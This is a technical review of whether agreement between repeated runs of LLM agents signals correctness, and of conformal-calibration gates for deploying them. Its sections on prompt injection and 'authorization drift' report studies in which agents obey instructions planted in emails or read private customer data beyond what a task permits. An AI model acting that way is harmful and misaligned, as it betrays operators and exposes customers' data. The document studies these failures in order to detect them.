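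| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 135 | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 123 | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 104 | 18 | 28 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 11 | 76 | 28 |

A filter that accepts only questions with consistent runs correctly rejects the "inconsistent, wrong" group, but it also rejects the "inconsistent, right" group, which is the largest of the four for Llama. It accepts the "consistent, wrong" questions, and requiring stricter agreement removes few of them. These questions make up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, which helps explain why disagreement is a weaker sign of error for Claude, the more accurate model.

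The unanimity rule hardly helps Gemini, which must often have reached the same wrong answer by different paths. The rule compares answers, and three Gemini runs agreed on a wrong one about 17% of the time (26.6% of the 64.7% answered). This explains the result better than the consistent errors Mehta blames, which the table identifies by comparing action sequences. Those errors occur on 18 questions and are no more common than GPT-5's. Comparing paths would have worked better, since Gemini's accuracy was 86.5% on the 61% of questions where its ten runs followed at most two sequences, although that takes ten runs instead of three.

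How Mehta grouped the answers probably matters too. On 21 comparison questions, 80% of Llama's runs were right, yet the most common answer accounted for only 62% of runs. If all the right answers had been grouped together, that figure would have been at least 80%. Either the grouping split right answers that differed only in wording, or the lenient marking accepted answers that differed in meaning. If the grouping split them by wording, the unanimity rule withheld some answers that agreed, and better grouping would let the agent answer more questions.

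### Where the runs diverge

Llama's runs diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama's accuracy was 71.7% on the questions where its runs diverged that early and 85.8% on the rest. This suggests that stopping the runs after two steps and comparing them could serve as an alarm that takes little compute.

An alarm based on disagreement at step 2 would barely work. Agreement at that step predicted whether the final majority answer was right with an AUROC of 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama, where 0.50 is chance. Runs that begin with different searches can still find the same paragraph, and runs that begin identically can go wrong together or go wrong later.

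Part of the weakness may come from how Mehta counted differences between runs. Only 74% of pairs of Claude runs matched at step 2, yet at most 6% of questions were counted as diverged by then, so the two figures must be based on different definitions of an action. Perhaps the step-by-step comparison included the wording of each search, while the count of diverged questions included only which tool the agent used. In that case the AUROC figures reflect many differences that didn't matter.

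In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) also found that runs diverge early. Six models did 19 office tasks, such as finding contacts and scheduling meetings, ten times each, and 60% of first divergences came in the first two steps. Yagubyan recommends checking only the first two tool calls against a stored run. But the easy tasks averaged 1.9 calls and the hard ones 3.0, so the first two calls were most of the run anyway.

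Yagubyan's comparison of tools and arguments is more useful. Runs succeeded 90% of the time where the order of tool calls was very similar across repetitions, and 61% where it was less similar. Similarity of arguments did not predict success. The marking scheme explains some of this gap, because a run that skips a required tool lowers the similarity and also counts as a failure. Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as date formats and search wording. A shop using an agent still can't ignore arguments, because they include the amount of a refund.

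### Longer tasks

Mehta's second experiment ran each agent five times on each of 50 software repairs from SWE-bench. Variation, measured here as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean, was 17.7% for Claude, 30.3% for GPT-5, 46.8% for Gemini and 68.9% for Llama, the same order as on HotpotQA. A model's tendency to vary may therefore carry over from one kind of task to another, though four models would be in the same order by chance one time in 24.

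The experiment can't show that repairs with more varied runs fail more often, because Mehta reports success rates for only ten of the tasks and three of the models, and doesn't break them down by task. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) later tested the repairs themselves, using newer versions of Gemini and Llama. Gemini fixed the bug in 50% of runs and GPT-5 in 44%, even though the length of Gemini's runs varied more. Variation in length was also almost unrelated to how much the commands differed between runs (a correlation of 0.14), so counting steps is a poor substitute for comparing what the agent did.

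### When the agent follows someone else's instruction

In these experiments, failure meant a wrong answer or an unfinished task. An agent can also do something its operator never wanted, and do it every time. One cause is prompt injection, in which a third party plants an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email.

In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed agents in simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tasks up to the moment they read such an instruction. They then let the agent continue several times from each of these points and recorded whether it complied. Most of their results come from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it acts ("thinking") or skip that step.

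Without thinking, Qwen3-8B complied in 42% of continuations, and the continuations split at only 7% of the starting points. With thinking, it complied in 32% and the continuations split at 28%. We can work out roughly what happened at the other starting points, taking four continuations from each:

| Qwen3-8B | All four comply | Split | All four refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 37–40% | 7% | 53–56% |
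| With thinking | 11–25% | 28% | 47–61% |

When the model ran without thinking, at least seven in eight compliant continuations came from starting points where all four continuations complied, so a gate that passes unanimous behaviour would have let them through. Thinking makes disagreement a more useful warning for this model, but many compliant continuations would still not be flagged.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a worse case. On the messaging tasks, turning on thinking raised its compliance from 83% to 98% and cut the share of splits from 30% to 3%, so the change would have looked like an improvement to anyone measuring only self-agreement.

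A split in this experiment always means that at least one continuation complied, so it would be worth checking. But the splits come only from cases with an injected instruction, and an operator would also need to know how often ordinary tasks split. Complete runs may vary more than these continuations, which share everything up to the injected text. The compliance rates also don't carry over to every model, since DeepSeek-v4-flash complied in only one of 120 continuations.

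A reference alone doesn't solve the problem, because the shop has stored runs for its test messages but none for the email that arrived this morning with a hidden instruction.

### When the agent oversteps by itself

Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to draft a follow-up email from a contact record. The record is enough for the job, but the agent also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox. ("Drift" here means going beyond the permitted limits within a run, not a change since an earlier version.)

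Thirteen models were each run four times on 648 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of runs. If it had the same 57% chance on every task, it would have overstepped at least once on 97% of them. It did so on only 66%, and it overstepped in 86% of its runs on those tasks. Two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B, also overstepped in more than half of their runs. On tasks where they overstepped at least once, they did so in 83–84% of runs. This rate was lower for models that overstepped less, such as Mistral Small 3.1 at 62%.

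Claude's figures imply that all four runs overstepped on at least 30% of the tasks, and that on somewhere between 12% and 36%, some runs overstepped and others did not. Checking for disagreement would therefore catch some of the overstepping but miss a large part of it. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because every task contained a tempting shortcut. The automatic check also accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs overstepped, which may have favoured tasks where the behaviour recurs.

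The most common kind of overstepping was reading data that the task didn't require, often in the first half of the run. If the shop's agent reads a customer's old private messages before every refund, comparing the final actions won't reveal it. Comparing whole action sequences won't either, because every run includes the same step, as will a reference recorded from this agent. Cao and colleagues detected overstepping by checking each tool call against a list of calls that the task did not permit, which would let the shop catch the agent on its first run.

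## Building a gate with a distribution-free guarantee

Agreement between runs gives the shop a score, but the shop still has to decide how much agreement is enough. Mehta's experiments took the best thresholds from the test questions themselves, so those thresholds carry no guarantee for new questions. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from the ranks of scores on examples that people have checked, so that a new example meets it with a known probability. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the checked examples and the new one are exchangeable.

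### From ranked answers to a threshold

Mouzouni applies this to repeated runs in four steps.

1. Run the agent the same number of times, say ten, on each of n messages. Rank the answer classes for each message by frequency, breaking ties at random.
2. Have a person find the highest-ranked acceptable answer for each message. Its rank is the message's score. If no run produced an acceptable answer, the score is infinity.
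3. Choose α, the accepted probability of returning no acceptable answer, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold M is the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new message, run the agent ten times again and return the M most frequent answer classes.

Suppose seven runs on the broken-kettle message end in a refund, two in an escalation and one in a request for a photo. If the returns policy requires escalation, the message scores 2. Coverage is the probability that the set returned in step 4 contains an acceptable answer.

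Suppose the shop checks 19 messages and sets α to 0.1. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the cutoff is the 18th-lowest score. If sixteen messages score 1, two score 2 and one scores infinity, the 18th score is 2, and the shop gets the two most frequent answers for each new message. If one of the messages that scored 2 had scored infinity instead, the 18th score would be infinity and no finite set would do. With eight or fewer checked messages, k would be larger than n, so no finite set would meet an α of 0.1, however well the agent did.

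Mouzouni describes the human effort as 50 to 100 quick judgments, in which a person marks the agent's top answer right or wrong. These judgments are enough to identify a score of 1, but not to distinguish a score of 2 from a score of infinity. In both sets of 19 messages, the reviewer would mark sixteen top answers right and three wrong. To find M, the reviewer has to read further down the list whenever the top answer is wrong.

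The rank also ignores the size of the lead. A refund has rank 1 whether it wins all ten runs or wins four while two other answers get three each. If M is 1, the procedure returns the top answer in both cases and never passes a message to a person. The procedure is a gate for deciding whether to deploy the agent on a task, which is how Mouzouni presents it, rather than for sorting individual outputs.

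Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, gave conformal guarantees without any access to a model's internals before Mouzouni did, although Mouzouni calls the rank score the first to do so. They based their score on the frequencies of sampled answers and, like Mouzouni, gave an infinite score to a correct answer that never came up. They pointed out that estimating a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 9,604 samples, whereas conformal calibration needs only the order of the scores. With few samples, many answers have the same frequency, so Su and colleagues added two terms to the score to separate tied answers, one for the entropy of the answers and one for each answer's similarity to the most frequent one.

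### Why the guarantee holds

The new message also has a score, although nobody has worked it out yet, so with the n checked messages there are n + 1 scores. Suppose first that they all differ. Because the messages are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list. It is therefore among the k lowest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α).

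If the new score is among the k lowest, at most k − 1 checked scores lie below it. M, the kth-lowest checked score, is therefore at least as high as the new score. This means the new message's acceptable answer has a rank of at most M, so the returned set includes it. In the example with 19 messages, this would happen with probability 18/20, exactly 90%, if the scores never tied.

When messages have equal scores, we order them at random. The new message is then still equally likely to take any position, and if it is among the first k, its score is at most M. With ties, its score can also be at most M when it comes later in the list, so ties can only raise coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) leaves ties out of its proof for simplicity. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates,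 2024) proves the result with ties included.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the agent is. Mouzouni concludes that the coverage guarantee holds for every agent, even one that is never right, but this fails when M is infinite. If the agent is never right, every score is infinite, so the new score equals the threshold. But none of the sampled answers is acceptable, so coverage is zero. The usual remedy is to return every possible answer, as *A Gentle Introduction* does. This is easy for a multiple-choice question but impossible for free text, and Mouzouni's procedure ranks only answers that appeared in the runs. A shop that gets an infinite threshold should treat the calibration as failed.

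### How far coverage can exceed the target

When scores never tie, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so it can't be far above the target. Mouzouni's coverage theorem includes the no-ties condition, but a later theorem omits it, as if the upper bound always held. Ranks often tie, and the example violates the condition because sixteen of its 19 scores were 1.

Suppose an agent's top answer is right on 97% of messages, and the shop has checked 50 messages with α = 0.1. The threshold will almost always be 1, so coverage will be about 97%. That is seven points above the 90% target, whereas a limit of 1/(n + 1) would be about two points. Mouzouni's result for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K was 95.6%, which is 5.6 points above the same target. With 500 checked questions, the limit would be 0.2 points.

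Angelopoulos and colleagues give an upper bound that allows for ties by adding the probability that the new score ties with at least one checked score. For ranks this probability is close to 1, so the bound is almost useless to the shop.

Extra coverage does no harm in itself. But Mouzouni uses the 1/(n + 1) bound to argue that 19 checked items are enough for conformal evaluation to have a smaller error than a language-model judge with a five-point bias, and that comparison has no basis without the bound.

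### The reliability level

So far the shop has chosen α and calculated how many answers to return. Mouzouni's reliability level reverses this by fixing the number of answers at one and asking for the highest target that the checked messages support:

reliability level = (number of calibration items whose most frequent answer is right) / (n + 1).

With 16 right out of 19, the level is 16/20, or 80%. Mouzouni describes the level as a lower bound on how often the top answer will be right in use, with a gap of at most 1/(n + 1).

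Suppose the agent's top answer is right on 47 of 50 checked messages. The reliability level is 47/51, or 92.2%, and on Mouzouni's reading the true rate lies between 92.2% and 94.1%. Fifty messages are too few to justify so narrow a range, because an agent with a true rate of 85.2% would still get 47 or more right 5% of the time. The exact one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is therefore about 85%, seven points below the reliability level.

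The level often overstates the agent's true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 90%, the level exceeds 90% whenever the agent is right on at least 46 of the 50 messages, which happens for 43% of calibration sets. For 11% of sets, the level is 94% or higher. Checking more messages makes the overestimates smaller but no less frequent. With 500 messages, the level still exceeds the true accuracy about 48% of the time.

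The level is best read as an estimate of accuracy with a small downward correction. If the true accuracy is p, the expected number of right answers is np, so the expected level is np/(n + 1), which is slightly below p. For the agent with 90% accuracy and 50 checked messages, the expected level is 88.2%.

The coverage theorem doesn't support the stronger reading, because it requires the shop to choose α before seeing the scores, and the reliability level uses an α calculated from them. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) studies this situation, in which someone fixes the size of the set and the data determine the error level. It builds on a result from *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025). An e-value is a non-negative quantity that averages at most 1, and with e-values, the true error rate divided by the claimed error rate also averages at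 most 1.

The reliability level satisfies this condition. If w of the n checked messages are wrong, the claimed error rate is (w + 1)/(n + 1). Let W be the number wrong among all n + 1 messages, including the new one. If the new message is wrong, then W = w + 1, and the message contributes 1 divided by the claimed rate, which is (n + 1)/W. If it is right, it contributes 0. By exchangeability, the new message is wrong with probability W/(n + 1) given W, so its average contribution is 1 when W is positive and 0 when W is zero.

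This guarantee is valid but weak for a single shop. If an agent with 90% accuracy gets 48 of 50 calibration messages right, the claimed error rate is 5.9%, but the true rate is 10%, about 1.7 times as high. The guarantee holds on average because this ratio is lower for other calibration sets, but the shop has only one set.

### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The coverage theorem has the same limitation, because its 90% is an average over both calibration sets and new messages. If many shops each checked their own messages, their coverage would average at least 90%, but some would have less.

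How far a shop's own coverage can fall below 1 − α depends on n. When the messages are independent draws from one distribution, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this coverage follows, at worst, a beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). With 19 messages and α = 0.1, up to 42% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and up to 8% give coverage below 80%. Ties between scores can only lower these percentages. Exchangeability alone isn't enough for this result, because it doesn't ensure that the distribution of the checked scores approaches the true distribution as more are checked.

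A shop that wants a guarantee for its own set of checked messages can use a higher score from the sorted list. With 50 messages and α = 0.1, the ordinary rule uses the 46th score. Using the 49th gives at least 95% confidence that the shop's coverage is 90% or more. With fewer than 29 messages, even the highest score is too low for 95% confidence. With 28, for example, there is a slightly more than 5% chance that all the scores fall within the lowest 90% of the distribution.

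### Accuracy among accepted outputs

Even with 90% coverage for its own calibration set, the shop still needs a way to decide which refunds to issue without review, because a customer-service agent has to act on one answer or pass the message to an employee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a gate by two quantities, the share of tasks answered and the average loss on those tasks. When every answer is either right or wrong, the average loss is the error rate among accepted answers.

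Coverage doesn't limit this error rate. Suppose M is 2 and the shop acts only when the returned set contains a single answer, which means that all ten runs agreed. Suppose also that all ten runs agree on 500 out of 1,000 messages, and that the agreed answer is wrong for 75 of them. The other 500 messages produce sets of two answers, and 25 of those sets contain no acceptable answer. Coverage is then exactly 90%, but 15% of the shop's automatic actions are wrong.

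An ordinary cut-off on the agreement score generally gives no distribution-free control of errors among accepted answers, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes. The shop needs a method that counts those errors directly.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use an exact binomial bound. Suppose a gate accepts m of the checked items and w of them are wrong. The upper bound b on the true error rate is the solution of

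Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to w,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. In words, b is the error rate at which w or fewer errors would occur with probability δ. The bound assumes independent draws from the distribution that the gate will face.

Here is a case in which the shop has checked 200 messages and compares three thresholds, with δ = 5%.

| Runs that must agree | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound, threshold fixed in advance | Upper bound, corrected for three thresholds |
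|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 90 | 0 | 0% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| At least 9 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| At least 8 | 150 | 7 | 4.7% | 8.6% | 9.8% |

Suppose the shop can tolerate errors in 6% of automatic actions. If it chose a threshold of nine runs before looking at the results, it could use that threshold and answer 60% of messages. If it instead tests all three thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes, it has three chances to accept a threshold whose true error rate is above 6%. Dividing δ by three corrects for this, but then only the unanimity rule passes, and the share of messages answered falls to 45%.

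Geifman and El-Yaniv make the same kind of correction, but they search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, so they only have to divide δ by the number of halvings. For 200 items, that would be eight, however many thresholds are possible. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that classified 93.5% of images correctly. With an error limit of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, the gate accepted 78.6% of test images, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. They chose the threshold using about 5,000 labelled images, far more than most teams would check by hand.

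The shop can also avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance. It tests the strictest threshold first, loosens it one step at a time, and stops at the first failure. The unanimity rule passes at 3.3%, requiring nine matching runs passes at 5.2%, and requiring eight fails at 8.6%, so the shop can use nine. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same exact bound to language-model answers and also loosens the threshold step by step to keep as many answers as possible.

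Risk-control methods limit the average error instead of giving a confidence bound. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish two such limits. The first limits the number of wrong accepted outputs per task received. A gate that accepts outputs for 100 of 1,000 messages could meet a 6% limit even if 60 of those outputs are wrong. The second limits the average share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is what the shop needs if it wants to trust the actions the gate lets through.

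The limit per task received is easier to meet. When answers are either right or wrong, the shop can use the loosest threshold at which (w + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the limit. Requiring eight matching runs gives 8/201, or 4.0%, which meets the 6% limit. The same threshold failed that limit under the confidence bound because the two procedures provide different guarantees.

Bai and Jin use a variant of the e-value to keep the expected share of accepted outputs that are wrong at or below a limit α. For each incoming task, they use the checked tasks to calculate a number whose product with the task's loss averages at most 1. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. When m tasks arrive together, the gate accepts k of them only if each accepted task's number is at least m/(kα). Each wrong accepted output adds 1/k to the share that is wrong, and 1/k is at most α/m times that task's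 number. Summing over all m tasks shows that the expected share is at most α.

This argument needs only exchangeability and holds for any number of checked tasks, but its guarantee is again an average over calibration sets and batches. The binomial bound is usually more useful for a shop that checks messages once and then uses the gate for months, because it gives 95% confidence in the particular gate the shop has built.

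Neither method can make agreement a better sign that an answer is correct. In the earlier example, 15% of unanimous answers were wrong. Unanimity is the strictest threshold that ten runs allow, so no threshold on agreement is likely to meet a 6% limit for that agent. A valid procedure will then usually accept no answers and send every message to an employee.

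## How the gate performed and where its guarantee stops

Mouzouni tested the procedure on five public benchmarks: TruthfulQA, GSM8K, MMLU, BigBench's film-recommendation task and HumanEval, which asks for short programs. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 answered each item ten times and the target coverage was 90%. M is the number of top-ranked answers the procedure returned.

| Benchmark | Test items | M | Coverage | Items with no right answer in 20 runs | Coverage on the other items |
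|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 409 | 1 | 97.6% | 0.5% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K | 500 | 1 | 95.6% | 2.4% | 98.0% |
| MMLU | 500 | 2 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| BigBench | 125 | 2 | 79.2% | 20.8% | 100% |
| HumanEval | 82 | 2 | 70.7% | 26.8% | 96.7% |

Coverage fell short of 90% on three of the five benchmarks, MMLU, BigBench and HumanEval. Chance doesn't explain this, since the upper ends of the 95% intervals are only 87%, 85% and 79%, respectively. Four smaller or open models likewise all reached at least 94.8% on GSM8K but stayed below 90% on MMLU.

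Every task was a single question and answer, so the paper doesn't test an agent that works in steps, despite having "AI Agents" in its title. The theorem would apply to such an agent if the messages were exchangeable. It is still unknown whether ten runs of the agent would contain an acceptable outcome often enough for a small set to cover it.

### When the right answer never comes up

An item scores infinity if none of its runs is acceptable. With a 90% target, the threshold also becomes infinite once more than about 10% of the checked items score infinity. This almost certainly happened on MMLU, BigBench and HumanEval, but the experiments still returned two answers. Mouzouni explains that M can't exceed the number of different answers in the runs. Limiting M this way is practical, but it gives up the guarantee.

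Mouzouni attributes the fault to the model, not the calibration. On "solvable" items, those with at least one right answer in 20 runs, coverage was at least 93% for every model and benchmark. An operator can't use this in advance, because the shop would have to know the right answer to tell whether today's message is solvable, and then it wouldn't need the gate. Mouzouni agrees that the figure is only useful as a diagnostic afterwards.

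The setup also nearly guarantees a high figure. HumanEval answers fall into only two classes, "passes the tests" and "fails", so a set of two includes every class that appeared in the ten runs. The procedure could miss one of the 60 solvable problems only if all of its passing programs appeared in runs 11 to 20, which happened twice.

Counting solvable items also favours erratic models. A model guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in 20 tries 99.7% of the time. This may be why Mistral Small had fewer unsolvable MMLU questions than GPT-4.1 (13.0% versus 15.2%), even though its most common answer was right less often.

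Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4.1's coverage on MMLU is 97.9%, averaged over 100 random splits, and 98.0% in a comparison of scoring methods. Mouzouni doesn't reconcile these figures with the 83.8%. If 20 runs produce no right answer for 15.2% of questions, coverage can't exceed about 85%. To reach 98%, the calculation would have to count about 94% of those unsolvable questions as covered.

A likely cause is the way the code scores a missing answer. If it assigns the next free rank instead of infinity, ten identical wrong answers put the missing correct answer at rank 2, and with M = 2 the question counts as covered. This would also explain why M was 2 on all three benchmarks that missed the target. The 83.8% figure is the more reliable one.

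*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) handles missing answers by adding a label, "everything else", for all the answers that haven't come up. A set with this label always counts as covering the right answer. For the shop, the label would mean passing the message to a person. The method decides when to include the label by estimating the chance of an unseen answer from the share of runs whose answer came up only once. On GSM8K, with a target of 95%, 16% of its sets included the label, compared with 61% and 70% for two earlier methods that Noorani and colleagues adapted to use it.

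This estimate fails when the runs repeat the same error. If all ten runs give the same answer, no answer appears only once, so the estimated chance of an unseen answer is zero whether the runs are right or wrong. If more than 10% of checked messages had ten identical wrong runs, a 90% target would require including the label in every set, and people would have to handle every message.

### The reliability level against measured accuracy

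The reliability level comes from the checked items, so the test items show how well it predicts the accuracy of the most frequent answer.

| Benchmark (GPT-4.1) | Reliability level | Accuracy on test items | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 96.8% | 97.6% | 96–99% |
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 95.6% | 93–97% |
| MMLU | 83.4% | 79.8% | 76–83% |
| BigBench | 75.4% | 76.8% | 69–83% |
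| HumanEval | 69.9% | 64.6% | 54–74% |

Measured accuracy was below the supposed lower bound by 3.6 points on MMLU and 5.3 points on HumanEval. Mouzouni states that the gap is at most 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2 points for MMLU and 1.2 for HumanEval. All five gaps, whether above or below the bound, are larger than this limit.

Sampling error alone can produce such gaps. GPT-4.1's top answer was right on 418 of the 500 checked MMLU questions and on 399 of the 500 test questions. Two random samples with the same true accuracy would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time. A difference at least as large as the one on HumanEval would occur about 40% of the time, and the HumanEval interval is wide enough to include the reliability level.

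The error matters when the level is used as a pass mark. Cohorte AI's *TrustGate* can block a release when the level is below 90%. With the 120 questions used in its example, an agent with a true accuracy of 88% would still pass about one time in five.

TrustGate also has a mode that runs the agent once per query and attaches the certified level to the result. But that level applies to the most common answer across several runs, and a single run can be less accurate. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 got 6.4% of questions wrong with one run and 4.6% with a vote over ten runs.

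### Grouping outputs by whether they are right

For HumanEval and TruthfulQA, Mouzouni sorted outputs into only two classes, right and wrong, using unit tests for HumanEval and GPT-4.1 as a judge at temperature 0 for TruthfulQA. A deployed gate may have neither a test nor a trustworthy judge, and without one it can't form these classes. With a reliable test, the shop would hardly need to count votes, since it could rerun the agent until an output passed.

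Grouping runs by correctness doesn't measure how often the most common answer is right, either. Suppose the returns policy allows either a refund or a replacement for the broken kettle, and ten runs produce three refunds, three replacements and four escalations. Six of the ten runs are right, but the most common action is escalation, which is wrong. The most common action can also be right when most runs are wrong, if the wrong runs are split among several different mistakes.

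On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 may also favour its own answers when it acts as judge. Mouzouni responds that coverage stayed at 96% or more when GPT-4.1 judged Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small. But those two models required M = 2, and with only two classes, a set of that size includes every label that came up. Coverage then required the judge to approve only one run in ten, so it doesn't test for favouritism. The reliability levels were 96.8% for GPT-4.1, 85.3% for Maverick and 84.8% for Mistral, and this difference could come from better answers, more favourable judging or both.

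Mouzouni also argues that coverage holds despite any mistake in grouping, because mistakes only make the sets larger. That is true of splitting, which lowers the right answer's rank and so raises its score, making the sets larger.

Wrong merging can have the opposite effect. If the grouping step ignores amounts, an agent that refunds $400 instead of $40 in half of its runs still scores 1 on every message, so M is 1. The calculated coverage is then 100%, even though half of the refunds are wrong.

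The shop can make the claim valid by checking the outputs it will send. It picks one output from each class by a fixed rule, has a person check that output, and uses the same rule and software on new messages. A class then counts as wrong if its chosen output is wrong, so bad merges raise the scores as they should. TrustGate lets users replace the person with a judge model, an option Cohorte AI describes as faster but less rigorous. The guarantee then covers only what the judge would approve.

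### An average over all messages

Coverage is an average over all queries, so it can meet the target while being much lower for some kinds of query. Suppose 900 of the shop's next 1,000 messages are simple refund requests, which the agent gets right 95% of the time, and 100 concern split parcels, which it gets right 45% of the time. The agent is right 90% of the time overall, but most customers with split parcels get a wrong answer. Mouzouni acknowledges that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual query without further assumptions about the data.

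The shop can get a guarantee for one type of message if it names the type in advance and calibrates on it separately. Each type then needs at least nine checked messages for a 90% target, and many more for a stable result. Types that nobody anticipated have no guarantee of their own.

### After the agent or its messages change

The guarantee applies to the agent that the shop calibrated and to messages like the ones it checked. An update to the model, prompt or tools breaks exchangeability, and so does a new mix of messages. The gate's guarantee therefore depends on the stability that a change detector is meant to check.

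In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned language models on one task after another, kept the old thresholds, and measured how far coverage fell. In the worst case, coverage for Llama-3 8B fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. With the smaller Pythia-1.4B, training on one language task cut coverage on an unrelated task from 87% to 34%, while accuracy on that second task changed by only two points.

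Their scores came from token probabilities, which can shift without changing the top answer. Mouzouni's procedure is less vulnerable to such shifts because, when M is 1, coverage equals the accuracy of the most common answer, so both must fall together.

A gate that accepts outputs above an agreement threshold can let through more errors after an update even if the agent's accuracy doesn't change. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 messages wrong, and its runs disagree enough on 80 of them for the gate to stop the output. After an update, it gets the same 100 messages wrong but gives the same wrong answer to each in all ten runs. Accuracy is still 90%, but 100 wrong actions now pass the gate instead of 20.

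Recalibration is the usual remedy. Shihab and colleagues kept 200 checked items per task and recomputed each task's threshold after every update. On a mixed sequence of tasks, this cut the loss of coverage from 33.1 points to 1.8. A single threshold for all tasks left a loss of 5.6 points, because it maintains coverage only on average across tasks.

Mouzouni thinks recalibration takes little work, since the updated model can answer the same checked questions again. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions with an answer key. But the shop's agent might respond to an old message with an action nobody has judged before, and someone would then have to judge it.

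Cohorte AI suggests recalibrating on a schedule, but after an unannounced update the shop has no guarantee until the next scheduled run. Cohorte AI also suggests asking a language model to write the calibration questions. These may be tidier than what customers write, which could break exchangeability from the start. Questions from production logs, which it also recommends, are much safer.

Reweighting adjusts for a change in the mix of messages. Suppose the shop checked its answers to 80 refund requests and got 76 right, and its answers to 20 messages about lost parcels and got 14 right, for an overall rate of 90%. Now suppose half of all messages are about lost parcels. Each checked refund request gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each parcel message gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share of right answers is 82.5%. The full method also gives the new message an infinite score and its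 own weight, which lowers the figure to 80.5% if that message is about a parcel.

With free text, the shop has to estimate the weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) consider this infeasible on raw prompts, so in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* they convert the prompts to embeddings, train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, and calculate the weights from its output. If the two groups differ a lot, the new prompt's weight can be so much larger than the others that the set grows to include every possible answer. Lin and colleagues prevent this by replacing that weight with the largest weight among the checked prompts.

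Reweighting works only if each question still has the same right answer as before, so it would fail if a new returns policy changed those answers. It also can't correct for a change in the agent. Hu and Su (2026) point out in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that if the questions are unchanged, every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't move.

If the correct answer is known soon after each decision, the threshold can be adjusted continuously. *Green SARC* (2026) does this for limits on the cost of AI agents' work. After a shift from short conversations to long ones, a fixed threshold with a 90% target covered 98.8% of cases, so it rejected work needlessly. Continuous adjustment brought coverage back to 90.0%. This method may not work for a shop's refund decisions, because the shop learns what a conversation cost as soon as it ends but may never find out that a refund was wrong.

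### A gate for several debating agents

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal calibration to three different models that debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds. Each model writes a probability for every option. The method averages these probabilities and forms a set of the options whose average reaches a threshold calibrated on checked questions. The system acts if the set contains exactly one option, passes the question to a person if it contains several, and triggers a full review if it is empty.

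Unlike Mouzouni's fixed M, this rule varies the size of the set with the strength of the models' preference, so it can sort individual questions. Every option also has a probability, even if no model favours it, so the right answer never has an infinite score. With a 95% target, coverage stayed between 93.0% and 97.6% on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, and on two other benchmarks. But the sets were larger. In law they averaged 6.9 options after the last round, and only 6% of questions ever reached a single option.

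After the last round, the models agreed on a wrong answer for 586 of the 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions. The method flagged 81.9% of these by returning more than one option, but it also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which they agreed on the right answer. About 1,575 of the 4,020 questions with agreement would go to a person. The agreed answer would be wrong for about 106 of the other 2,445, or 4.3%, compared with 14.6% if the system always acted on agreement. In mathematics the method flagged only 11.4% of the wrong agreements.

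A simple rule that escalates unless the top option's average probability is at least 0.95 did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of wrong agreements and 26.8% of right ones. Calibration adds the coverage guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer. Like any coverage guarantee, this one does not limit errors among the answers the system acts on. It also applies only to a round chosen in advance, not to a system that stops as soon as one option remains.

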